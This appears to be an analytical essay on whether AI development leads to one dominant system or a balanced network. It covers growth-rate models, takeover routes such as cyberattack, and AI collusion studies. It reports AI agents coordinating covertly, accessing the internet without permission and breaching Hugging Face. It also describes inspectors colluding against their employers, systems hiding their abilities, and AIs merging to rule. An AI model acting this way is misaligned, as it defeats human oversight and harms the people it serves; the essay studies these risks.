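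Some kinds of improvement could be faster than training a successor. An AI might learn new skills while it works, as people do. It could also rewrite the ordinary software around the model in days. Nobody knows how far such changes could go, so Millidge's doubts are reasonable but depend heavily on how companies train AI now.

### How much a head start is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, but one is *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by however much it improved in the last *L* months. If ability doubles every *d* months, the ratio between them is

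2^(*L*/*d*).

| Ability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Three months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Week | 20 times | About 8,000 times | About 67 million times |

The same three-month lead could therefore be worth almost nothing or an enormous amount. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) gives a rough idea of the current rate of progress. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on computing power rises to about 2.5 times its previous level, and better algorithms make each unit go about three times as far. Together these raise "effective compute" about tenfold a year, doubling it roughly every three and a half months. At that rate, a three-month lead amounts to about 1.8 times as much effective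 compute.

If ability grows exponentially, a leader that stays the same number of months ahead of its rival keeps the same ratio of ability. If growth is slower than exponential, the ratio shrinks. Suppose ability rises by one unit a month and the leader is three months ahead. When the rival has 10 units the leader has 13, a ratio of 1.3, but when the rival has 100 the leader has 103, a ratio of 1.03, and the difference hardly matters.

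If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio of the leader's ability to its rival's rises even if the lead stays at three months. In the simplest model of this kind, each doubling of ability takes half as long as the one before, so ability approaches infinity at a fixed date. When the leader is six months from that date, a rival three months behind is nine months from it, and the leader is 1.5 times as capable. When the leader has one month left, the ratio is four, and when it has three days left, the ratio is about 31.

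No real system would become infinitely capable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that even in theory, this happens only under strict conditions. Ord calls the time an AI takes to build a better one the generation time. Unless the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero quickly enough, ability stays finite at every date, however large the gain in each generation. Training runs and experiments probably can't become arbitrarily short.

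Growth can still be much faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose each generation's ability equals the previous generation's plus the square of it. Starting from 2, the series runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806. A rival one generation behind would face a leader three times as capable, then seven times, then 43 times. Long training runs limit how many generations ahead a leader can get, but not how much capability each generation adds. Ord accordingly counts a wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind as one of the dangers of self-improvement.

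### Why a high ratio may not mean dominance

A leader that wants to rule has to overcome everyone who would resist it. If it is 1.4 times as capable as each of four rivals, it has only about a quarter of the group's combined capability. Millidge points out that being bigger might help a leader grow faster, as it does for empires in strategy games, but expects weaker rivals to join forces against it.

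The ratio also depends on what "ability" means. Many models define it as the amount of useful work an AI can get from a given number of chips. An AI that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of itself, but they may not solve a hard problem twice as fast. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described a pessimistic case he called an "intelligence fizzle", where each equal gain in results requires multiplying the effort. If every tenfold increase in effort produced one more step of progress, an 8,000-fold advantage would produce fewer than four steps.

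But a small advantage in capability might be enough if it happened to include a way through everyone else's defences. The time an attack takes can therefore matter as much as how far ahead the leader is overall.

Millidge considers cyberattack the fastest route to power. An AI that broke into its rivals' computers could delete their models, or plant small errors that would spoil their research without anyone knowing why. An attack with a biological weapon might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections or cornering markets would probably take too long when competitors are months apart.

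AI systems have broken into another company's computers without instructions to do so, which gives us some evidence about the cyber route. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its internal AI agents a set of security tests. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was far from a takeover, because the agents were after private information and were not trying to disable a competitor.

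The same skills also help defenders. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Whoever finds a flaw first can exploit it or fix it, but a fix protects only those who install it.

### The polarity problem

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of how likely a single winner is the "polarity problem". Their basic model compares the time the leader needs to attack with the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to defend itself. They assume both AIs take equally long to become powerful, so that time cancels out, and a gradual rise doesn't rule out a single winner. But this assumption hides an important effect of the pace of improvement. When AI improves faster, the same lag puts the leader further ahead in ability, and a more capable leader could probably attack sooner.

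The leader is certain to win in this model if the lag alone is longer than the attack, or if a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example of someone who expects the lag to last months and an attack or defence to take days. They assign a probability to each possible order of the three times, and the probabilities of the orders in which the leader is certain to win add up to 92%. These probabilities are illustrative guesses, but any estimate that made attacks much shorter than lags would give a similar result.

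The leader's chance of winning can depend heavily on the length of its lead. Suppose the rival is about 15 days behind, an attack takes about 30 days and a defence takes about three. Allowing for a few days' uncertainty in each figure, the leader has only about a 0.3% chance of winning. If the rival were 30 days behind instead, the same calculation would give the leader about a 75% chance.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards expecting attacks to be faster than defences, at least at first. If each side has the resources to find only one flaw, the attacker will probably find one the defender missed, and the attack will succeed. Defenders do better when they can find and repair almost every flaw. The lag between one project and the next should shrink as more projects compete, because the additional projects fill the gaps. It could grow again if progress came in unpredictable jumps.

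Their model is useful because it replaces a vague argument about superiority with three quantities that people could try to estimate or change. But nobody has measured how long a superintelligence would need to disable its rivals, and it might not be able to disable them at all.

### Models of a software-driven explosion

Recent economic models ask whether AI could speed up its own development through better software alone, without waiting for new chip factories. Ord sets out the usual version. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI systems and *C* the computing power available to run them. The amount of AI research labour is then *C* × *A*. Progress depends on this labour, but with two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers duplicate one another's work, which the model represents by raising labour to a power λ of at most 1. Good ideas also become harder to find, which it represents with a number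 β greater than zero. If computing power stays fixed, the speed of progress is proportional to

*A*^(1 + λ − β).

If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, each improvement speeds up the next by more than diminishing returns slow it down, and growth accelerates toward infinity. A λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.5 give a power of 1.3, so growth is explosive. Swapping the two values gives a power of 0.7 and slower-than-exponential growth.

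Most of the dispute is about which case we are in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed the most detailed evidence then available, from Erdil and colleagues, and found it inconclusive, though it suggested that returns might be high enough for an explosion. The paper noted that the usual model assumes research takes only thought, although researchers also need computing power for experiments. The model also leaves out growth in computing power, which would make an explosion easier.

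Chan and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use more recent estimates by Ho and Whitfill. These combine the two opposing effects in a number, *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress can accelerate only if *r* is above 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are very uncertain. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

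Chan and colleagues also estimate that once AI could match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support at least the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. This is a strong reason to take an intelligence explosion seriously, but the new researchers would all share the same chips for their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well research labour can substitute for computing power. If it substitutes well, a vast AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips by designing cleverer experiments. If it doesn't, most of that workforce would be waiting for chips. The two substitute well in their basic model, but not in a version where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues think nobody yet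 knows which version is closer to the truth. Small experiments may reveal little about large systems, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones and might learn to do it better.

Other bottlenecks could slow progress. The largest training runs can take three months or more. A few tasks may remain hard to automate, and in fields like biology AI may have to wait for slow real-world experiments. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but are probably approaching it.

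Genewein and colleagues use a cautious estimate that algorithms now become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a three-month lead in software makes the leader's algorithms about 1.3 times as efficient as a rival's. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would make them about 16 times as efficient, or nearly 90 times on the higher estimate of sixfold a year. These are large advantages, though far below the factor of 8,000 that comes from weekly doubling. They also assume that the rival follows the same path three months later with the same amount of hardware. A rival with more chips could make up part of the gap, and one that could copy the leader's methods might close it.

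A fast explosion therefore need not produce a single winner. If several companies automated their research within weeks of one another and knew roughly the same methods, they might all advance rapidly together. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but they also say the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power.

### The evidence of late 2026

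The leading companies seem to be close together. Several laboratories looked nearly level when Millidge wrote in January 2026, and more than one company uses AI to assist its research. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI reports that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google reports that AI plays some part in almost all its coding and technical design. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

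These reports can't show who is ahead, because each company measures something different. A company where AI writes most of the code may still leave the hardest research decisions to people.

Models that anyone can download are somewhat further behind. Edwards and Emberson, whom Chan and colleagues cite, put the lag between the best open models and the best closed ones at four months in May 2026. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of about 2.2 in four months. Such a short lag makes it hard for a leading company to keep today's abilities to itself. It is weaker evidence about future abilities, because a four-month lead would be a much bigger advantage if progress sped up.

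One result suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are also close in advanced research. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science relied on, held that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In 2026 each company published a refutation produced by AI, and Genewein and colleagues cite both. One company may still have been able to do this for some time before the other, since the publication dates don't show when each refutation was found.

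Being first would matter more if the discovery could be used as a weapon. For example, one company's AI might find a weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet, and its rivals might need months to switch to something safer.

In the polarity problem's terms, that would be a defence time of months. If the company kept the weakness secret and exploited it, its rivals might not have their defences ready in time, even if they were only weeks behind overall. The danger would be smaller if another company found the same weakness and warned everyone.

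Evidence on research speed suggests that leads may grow larger in future. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues think even full automation within the next few years is a serious possibility, though they stress how uncertain this is. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

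If every leading company gets the same speed-up, the gap between them stays about the same in months, but each month represents more progress. If the leader gets a larger speed-up than the others, its lead grows. A company whose research runs 1.5 times as fast as its rival's gains the equivalent of six months of the rival's work every year. This could happen without any sudden leap, and it would be easy to miss if the company kept its best research systems for its own use.

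The evidence suggests that a decisive lead is unlikely with the current gaps between companies and the current pace of progress, but much less unlikely if AI research becomes fully automated. A lead of a few months could then matter more than a lead of years did before. If full automation is only a few years away, there is little time to find out how it would change the gaps between companies.

Public rankings give only a partial warning, because companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. Two companies that look level might be months apart, and one that looks behind might be ahead. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems are improving. Comparing these reports would show whether one company had begun to pull ahead.

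## Would many systems hold one another in check?

A broad network is possible if the leading AI systems stay close enough in capability that none can overpower all the rest. People would then depend on the systems to restrain any that became dangerous. Supporters of a network expect the systems to do this to protect themselves. Sceptics worry that the systems would gain more by cooperating with one another at people's expense.

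### How a coalition could stop a leader

A system that can beat any one rival may still lose to several of them together. Millidge explains this with computer games in which players build empires. A player who gets ahead of the game's built-in opponents usually wins, because more land brings more people, science and soldiers, and these bring more land. But when several people play against each other, they can all see where the leader's growth will end, so the weaker players tend to ally against the leader while they still can. Many of these games settle into two alliances of nearly equal strength.

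Millidge thinks something similar happened in Europe around the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Before then, revolts, civil wars and other internal problems were the main obstacle to one empire ruling the world. Later states could hold huge empires together, so coalitions of other states became the main obstacle. AI systems might never face these internal problems, because copies of one system could exchange information far faster than people can talk and might have no selfish aims to pursue at the expense of the whole. If so, nearly all the resistance to a growing AI would have to come from outside it.

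The size of the coalition needed to check a leader depends on the lead. Suppose four rivals are each three months behind the leader, and their strengths simply add up. Together they are stronger than the leader unless ability doubles in less than about six weeks. But each would prefer the others to do the fighting. If two stay neutral, the leader is stronger than the other two if ability doubles in less than three months. Effective compute now doubles about every three and a half months, so two rivals together would be just strong enough today, if effective compute were a fair measure of strength.

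### How the balance could fail

Very fast growth could leave a coalition too little time to act. AI systems might negotiate an alliance in seconds, but the governments and companies that control them could take weeks to agree. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader's advantage increases during those weeks, and a coalition that would have been strong enough at the start may be too weak by the time it acts.

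A coalition also has to know whom to oppose. Players of a strategy game usually have some idea of how large the leader's empire is, but if a company keeps its best AI for its own use, its rivals can't see how capable that AI is. An AI that hid its abilities might mislead even its owner. The others might then find out who was ahead only when the leader attacked.

A leader that expects its rivals to form a coalition has a reason to attack before they unite, particularly if its advantage is temporary. The rivals also have a reason to strike early. The threat of a coalition therefore keeps the peace only if the allies could survive a first attack and still punish the attacker.

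The rival AI systems could also settle their differences without involving people, since they could all gain by avoiding a war. Millidge suggests that they might agree to share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. People with little power would then have little claim to a share. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, until no Polish state remained in 1795. A balance of power protects those who have power, so it would protect people only if they kept some or if the powerful systems cared what happened to them.

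### Cooperation at people's expense

AI systems may be unusually good at cooperating, partly because many of them share an origin. *Distributional AGI Safety* points out that the agents in a group may be copies of a single model, which reduces conflicts between their goals. One coordinating agent could also deal directly with every member, whereas a human organisation needs layers of managers. This makes the group more effective, but also more dangerous to outsiders if the shared goals are bad. Even agents with different owners may not be independent of one another.

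Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 700 of the OpenAI agents that coordinated before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took part in it. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call this puzzling in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, because game theory normally predicts that agents won't make such sacrifices.

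Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when agents can read each other's source code. Their results are easiest to follow with an example of two AI inspectors whose job is to report each other's misconduct. If both stay silent, each gets 2 points. If both report, each gets nothing. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the silent one loses 1. Whatever the other does, each inspector does better by reporting, so both should report, which is what their employers want. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

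Now suppose each inspector can read the other's program before acting, and each follows the rule "stay silent only if I can prove that the other will stay silent". Earlier work by Critch and colleagues showed that, given enough room to search for a proof, both find one and stay silent, even though each inspector's silence depends on proof of the other's. Neither gains by switching to a program that reports, because the other would then report too.

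Duclaux and colleagues used computer-checked proofs to work out how eight simple programs would behave towards one another, then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, which in the inspectors' case means collusion. When the programs could learn less about one another, they generally cooperated less.

These programs are much simpler than language models, and nobody can prove much about a language model's behaviour from its billions of internal numbers. But a language model can write a program to act for it and read another model's program. According to *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code.

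AI systems might go further and merge, or build the joint successor that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Suppose two equally strong AIs are considering a war that would destroy 40% of what they both want and leave the rest to the winner. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 60%, so each can expect 30% by fighting, but would get 50% by agreeing to share. A joint successor would secure the agreement, because neither side would remain to break it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect lies about strength to spoil such bargains, but lying is harder if the two can inspect each other. If all the systems in a network combined in this way, they would become a single ruling agent without a war.

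The abilities that keep a network of AI systems orderly also make collusion easier. Whether the systems are enforcing a treaty that protects people or a secret agreement against people, they have to detect cheating, make promises hold and punish any system that breaks its promises. Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling how much AI systems can know about one another. For example, people might not tell an AI inspector which system it is inspecting. But trading partners would need to read each other's code to make the open contracts hoped for in the Foresight Institute chapter, and what they learned while trading could help them collude as inspectors.

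### A network of five systems

Suppose a network has five equally powerful members, and each has a 0.7 chance of being trustworthy, meaning that it would protect people when it mattered. If their fates are independent and a majority is enough to contain the rest, the network is safe when at least three are trustworthy. The chance of that is

10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2 + 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 0.7^5 ≈ 0.84.

If attack is so much easier than defence that one bad member can ruin everything, all five have to be trustworthy, and the chance falls to 0.7^5, or about 0.17. If all five came from the same training and share any flaw it produced, they are either all trustworthy or all untrustworthy. The chance is 0.7, the same as for a single system, whether or not one bad member can ruin everything.

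Real systems would probably fall between independence and a completely shared fate. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI stock predictions, represents this with a hidden factor that raises or lowers every member's chances together. The table applies the same model to the five systems with a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they all share the same fate.

| Chance that each is trustworthy | Correlation | Network safe if a majority is enough | Network safe if all five are needed |
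|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The result depends on how reliable each member is, how independent the members are, and how many good members the network needs, which depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Variety among the members helps here only if a good majority is enough and each member is more likely than not to be trustworthy. With 25 independent members, the chance that a majority is trustworthy is 0.98 if each member has a 0.7 chance of being trustworthy, but only 0.15 if each has a 0.4 chance.

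If one bad member can ruin everything, each additional independent system adds another chance of disaster. Even if each member is 99% reliable, a network of 100 has only a 37% chance of being safe. So even if two people agree on everything else about AI, the one who expects attack to have a large advantage has good reason to want fewer powerful systems, and the one who expects defence to win has good reason to want more.

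The example also leaves out ways that trustworthy systems could do harm together. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three competing AI booking services that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people are unable to dine, although every system did its job. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that cooperation is a property of the whole group, and that developers should test AI systems among others that adapt to them.

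### Experiments on cooperation and collusion

Nobody has measured how trustworthy a superintelligence would be, but experiments with current models show that cooperation depends heavily on who made the model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four leading models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3%.

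Whether models cooperate also depends on the circumstances. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models in social dilemmas, where each player gains by being selfish but everyone loses if all are. In one, a small OpenAI model cooperated 99% of the time when it could see only the previous round, but 25% of the time when it could see the last 80. One of Google's small models cooperated almost every time in both cases. A short test could therefore mislead us about how a system would treat people, or other systems, over a long period. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some capable models withheld help from their partners even though the task was cooperative and they lost nothing by helping.

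Most experiments on collusion use pricing because the results are easy to measure. Sellers that tacitly cooperate keep prices higher than sellers that compete. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on open DeepSeek models set prices over many rounds.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar, patient agents | 22% |
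| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

These results are fairly encouraging for supporters of a network. Collusion weakened when the agents had different aims or information, and it almost disappeared with five sellers. But differences in ability hardly affected prices, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

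*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives more reason for concern. Four sellers used inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in eleven combinations, each run 20 times. When all four used Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. The figure was 72% for Google's Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek's model. Sellers using OpenAI's model captured none, but only because they set prices even higher than a monopolist would and lost customers.

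On average, markets that mixed models did not differ significantly in collusion from markets with one model. The only mixed market that was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market had one seller from each developer. Four sellers were enough to weaken collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiment but not in Lee's Claude and Gemini markets, so a large number of members isn't a dependable safeguard.

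How people deploy a model can matter as much as which model they choose. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents with detailed market histories, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that set prices less often and worked from summaries moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. These results fit Duclaux and colleagues' finding that more information about others makes cooperation easier, although the two experiments are very different.

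Rules can help if someone enforces them. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but instructions not to collude did not. This gives some support to the market safeguards that the researchers at Google DeepMind propose. However, overcharging customers is very different from taking over the world. The agents in the experiments by Lee and by Keppo and colleagues also had instructions to maximise profit. Their collusion served the firms they worked for, so it is weak evidence about whether AI systems would betray their own users.

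### How similar the leading models are

Models from different companies make similar mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had also answered each question, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. If the models' errors had been independent, the models' majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right only 72% of the time, no better than the best single model.

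Kohli also calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *c*, the formula is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*).

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models would hardly have helped, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, here about 2.6. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that at a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters give about as steady a result as ten independent ones. Majority voting can still approach certainty if the shared influences never make the voters more likely to be wrong than right, so the main danger is a flaw that misleads most of them at once.

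Such flaws seem to be common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. A majority of 15 models answered correctly on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Unanimously Bullish* found an even closer match in stock predictions, where three companies' models were equivalent to only 1.03 independent voters.

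Using models from several developers helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same family and at 0.34 between models from different families. Its panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still did better than any one judge.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same for more capable models. The second study also suggests that a different basic design may not be enough to make models err differently, so changing designs alone may not produce a varied network.

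People can adjust a network's voting rules to account for shared errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks to work out when a simple majority is the wrong standard. The best threshold depends on how often the models fail together and which mistakes do more harm. A network might require four of its five members to approve a dangerous experiment but only two to stop one. No threshold can help when all five make the same mistake.

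These studies measure mistakes on questions, and nobody knows whether dangerous goals would be as similar across models as those mistakes are. Models from different developers differ greatly in how much they cooperate, which suggests that their dispositions vary more than their blind spots do. If so, AI systems from different companies might disagree about whether to betray people, which would help when a majority can contain the rest. But shared blind spots would still make it harder for the systems to catch one another's deceptions, because a trick that fooled one might also fool the others.

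### Attack and defence in late 2026

Cyberattacks provide the best current evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In September 2026, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that a defender's AI can break the system it is supposed to protect, while an attacker has much less to lose from a mistake. At the time, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, and attacks had not risen comparably.

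By early November, AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's head as saying that Linux kernel developers alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. The same official warned that incidents would rise to an unprecedented degree because attackers could now exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale.

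Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined existing hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, so the main change was in cost, speed and persistence. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) went further, warning that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risks for every organisation.

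So far, this looks more like a world where good members can contain bad ones than one where a single bad member ruins everything. Organisations with good basic security can still stop most of these attacks, and defenders have models as capable as the attackers'. But the trend over the autumn favoured attackers, at least against the many organisations that are slow to install fixes. It is also unclear how much of this would apply to a conflict between superintelligences, which might find entirely new weaknesses and repair their own systems within minutes.

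The balance also varies by field. Proofs like seL4's favour the defenders of some software, while a deadly pathogen would favour the attacker. A network has to survive every kind of attack, so the field where attack is easiest determines how many of the network's members must be trustworthy.

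## Whose values would last under one ruler and under competition?

A network could avoid both conquest and collusion and still lose what people care about, because competition affects which values spread. A single ruling superintelligence would have no competitors, but its founders' mistakes about what is good might last as long as it did.

### How competition changes values

Suppose two groups of AI systems each own half of an economy. One reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10% a year. The other spends some of its income on things it values for their own sake, such as art or looking after people, and grows by 8%. After 100 years the second group is about 2,200 times richer than it was, but its share of the economy has fallen from 50% to 14%. After 250 years its share is 1%.

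Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It may run out of resources and die out, or it may survive indefinitely with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. The group in the example suffers only the second, milder fate. Bostrom thinks even this would be a disaster, because nearly everything in reach would go to purposes that nobody finds worthwhile. Someone who mainly wants people and their descendants to live well might disagree, as long as those people's property stayed safe.

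Bostrom describes how values could disappear while technology and wealth keep advancing. In his scenario, people can copy their minds into computers. Some copies find it cheaper to hire a specialised program for arithmetic, then one for language, and finally one that makes their personal decisions. Copies that still think for themselves are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. The economy might end up consisting of programs that aren't conscious, with nobody left to enjoy the wealth it produces. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but do only drudgery, because friendship, humour and play no longer help anyone compete.

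Play and art might survive as a form of display, much as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it. But Bostrom points out that advanced minds could prove their qualities with less effort by letting auditors inspect them. He doesn't claim that either scenario is likely, but he argues against assuming that evolution will keep producing better things because it has done so until now. That record is weak evidence, since only creatures on planets where evolution went fairly well can look back on it.

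Humans have also been lucky to reproduce slowly. Most people don't try to have as many children as possible, and even those who do need years to raise them. Economic growth has therefore outpaced population growth for about two centuries, and average incomes have risen. If copied minds or AI systems multiplied as fast as they could, incomes would fall towards the minimum they need to keep running, leaving little to spend on anything else.

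### The race to colonise space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how selection would shape groups racing to colonize space. Their ships, which Hanson calls seeds, land at a star, build up resources and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. The race lasts long enough for the fastest colonists to make up the front of the wave of colonization.

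A colony at the front launches many seeds, but on average only one survives to found another colony. If more than one survived, some colonists could trade a little of this growth for speed, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. Building tougher seeds also helps. In the model, a million seeds that are twice as good at getting through do only as well as a trillion ordinary ones, and so do a thousand that are twice as good again. Colonists at the front therefore have to put the race ahead of whatever the first colonists cared about.

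The paper's model allows for large regions behind the front with plenty of unused resources, although its title suggests that the race would use up everything. Only a few stragglers would remain in those regions, all hurrying to catch up. In that case, the loss would be that hardly anyone stayed to put the resources to good use.

Colonists with other values could compete well by copying the racers' ships and tactics and adding an instruction to start building a worthwhile society once no empty stars remain within reach. The instruction would take up almost no room. Even if it slowed a ship by one part in a billion, after travelling five billion light-years the ship would be only five light-years behind, about the distance between neighbouring stars. The universe's expansion also puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race has to end, which limits how long small disadvantages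 can add up.

The effect of small differences in the number of descendants depends on how many generations there are. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model assumes short journeys and therefore many generations, while settlers who make much longer journeys would need only a few. If people who hold a value have 1% fewer descendants than their rivals in each generation, their numbers relative to those rivals would fall by about 10% in ten generations, but by more than 99.99% in a thousand.

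Patience could work on Earth too. AI systems that care about people could reinvest everything for now and help people later. But an economy has no obvious point where growth ends, as expansion into space does when no stars are left to claim, so each group might keep waiting for the others to stop reinvesting. The patient group would also have to defend its share and keep its values unchanged while it waited.

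Machines may be able to keep their values unchanged more easily than living things can. Bostrom expects advanced minds to be able to check their copies so thoroughly that random errors almost never get through. Changes from learning, upgrades and new combinations of programs would be harder to predict. Even perfect copying wouldn't help if some of the original population already wanted only growth, because they would multiply without any mutation.

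In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that the mix of behaviour among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His earlier model therefore shows where a race without coordination would lead, but doesn't rule out an agreement before the race begins.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar danger much closer to the present. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to run. Wages have made up around 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, which limits the damage it can do.

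If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, people lose this influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. Each decision to hand over a task may be reasonable. As in the example of the two groups, people could grow richer for a time while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI would outbid people for land and energy, and they would struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy.

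Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the obvious remedies might fail. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer need their taxes. The closest existing cases are "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from oil or other resources and tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, concludes that countries should pass such taxes before their governments lose the incentive to do so. It exaggerates its comparison with oil states by saying that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway was a democracy long before it found its large oil reserves, and it has remained one. This supports the paper's advice to act early, because it suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced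 them.

According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI will progress without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because people who were losing their incomes would still have votes for some time and might use them to restrict AI or claim a share of its profits.

### Could property and law protect people?

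*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people don't need wages if they own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition from new copies would probably keep those wages low, and governments could tax the wages. Because humans would have most of the money, they would also decide which books, films and ideas sell, even if AI produced them all.

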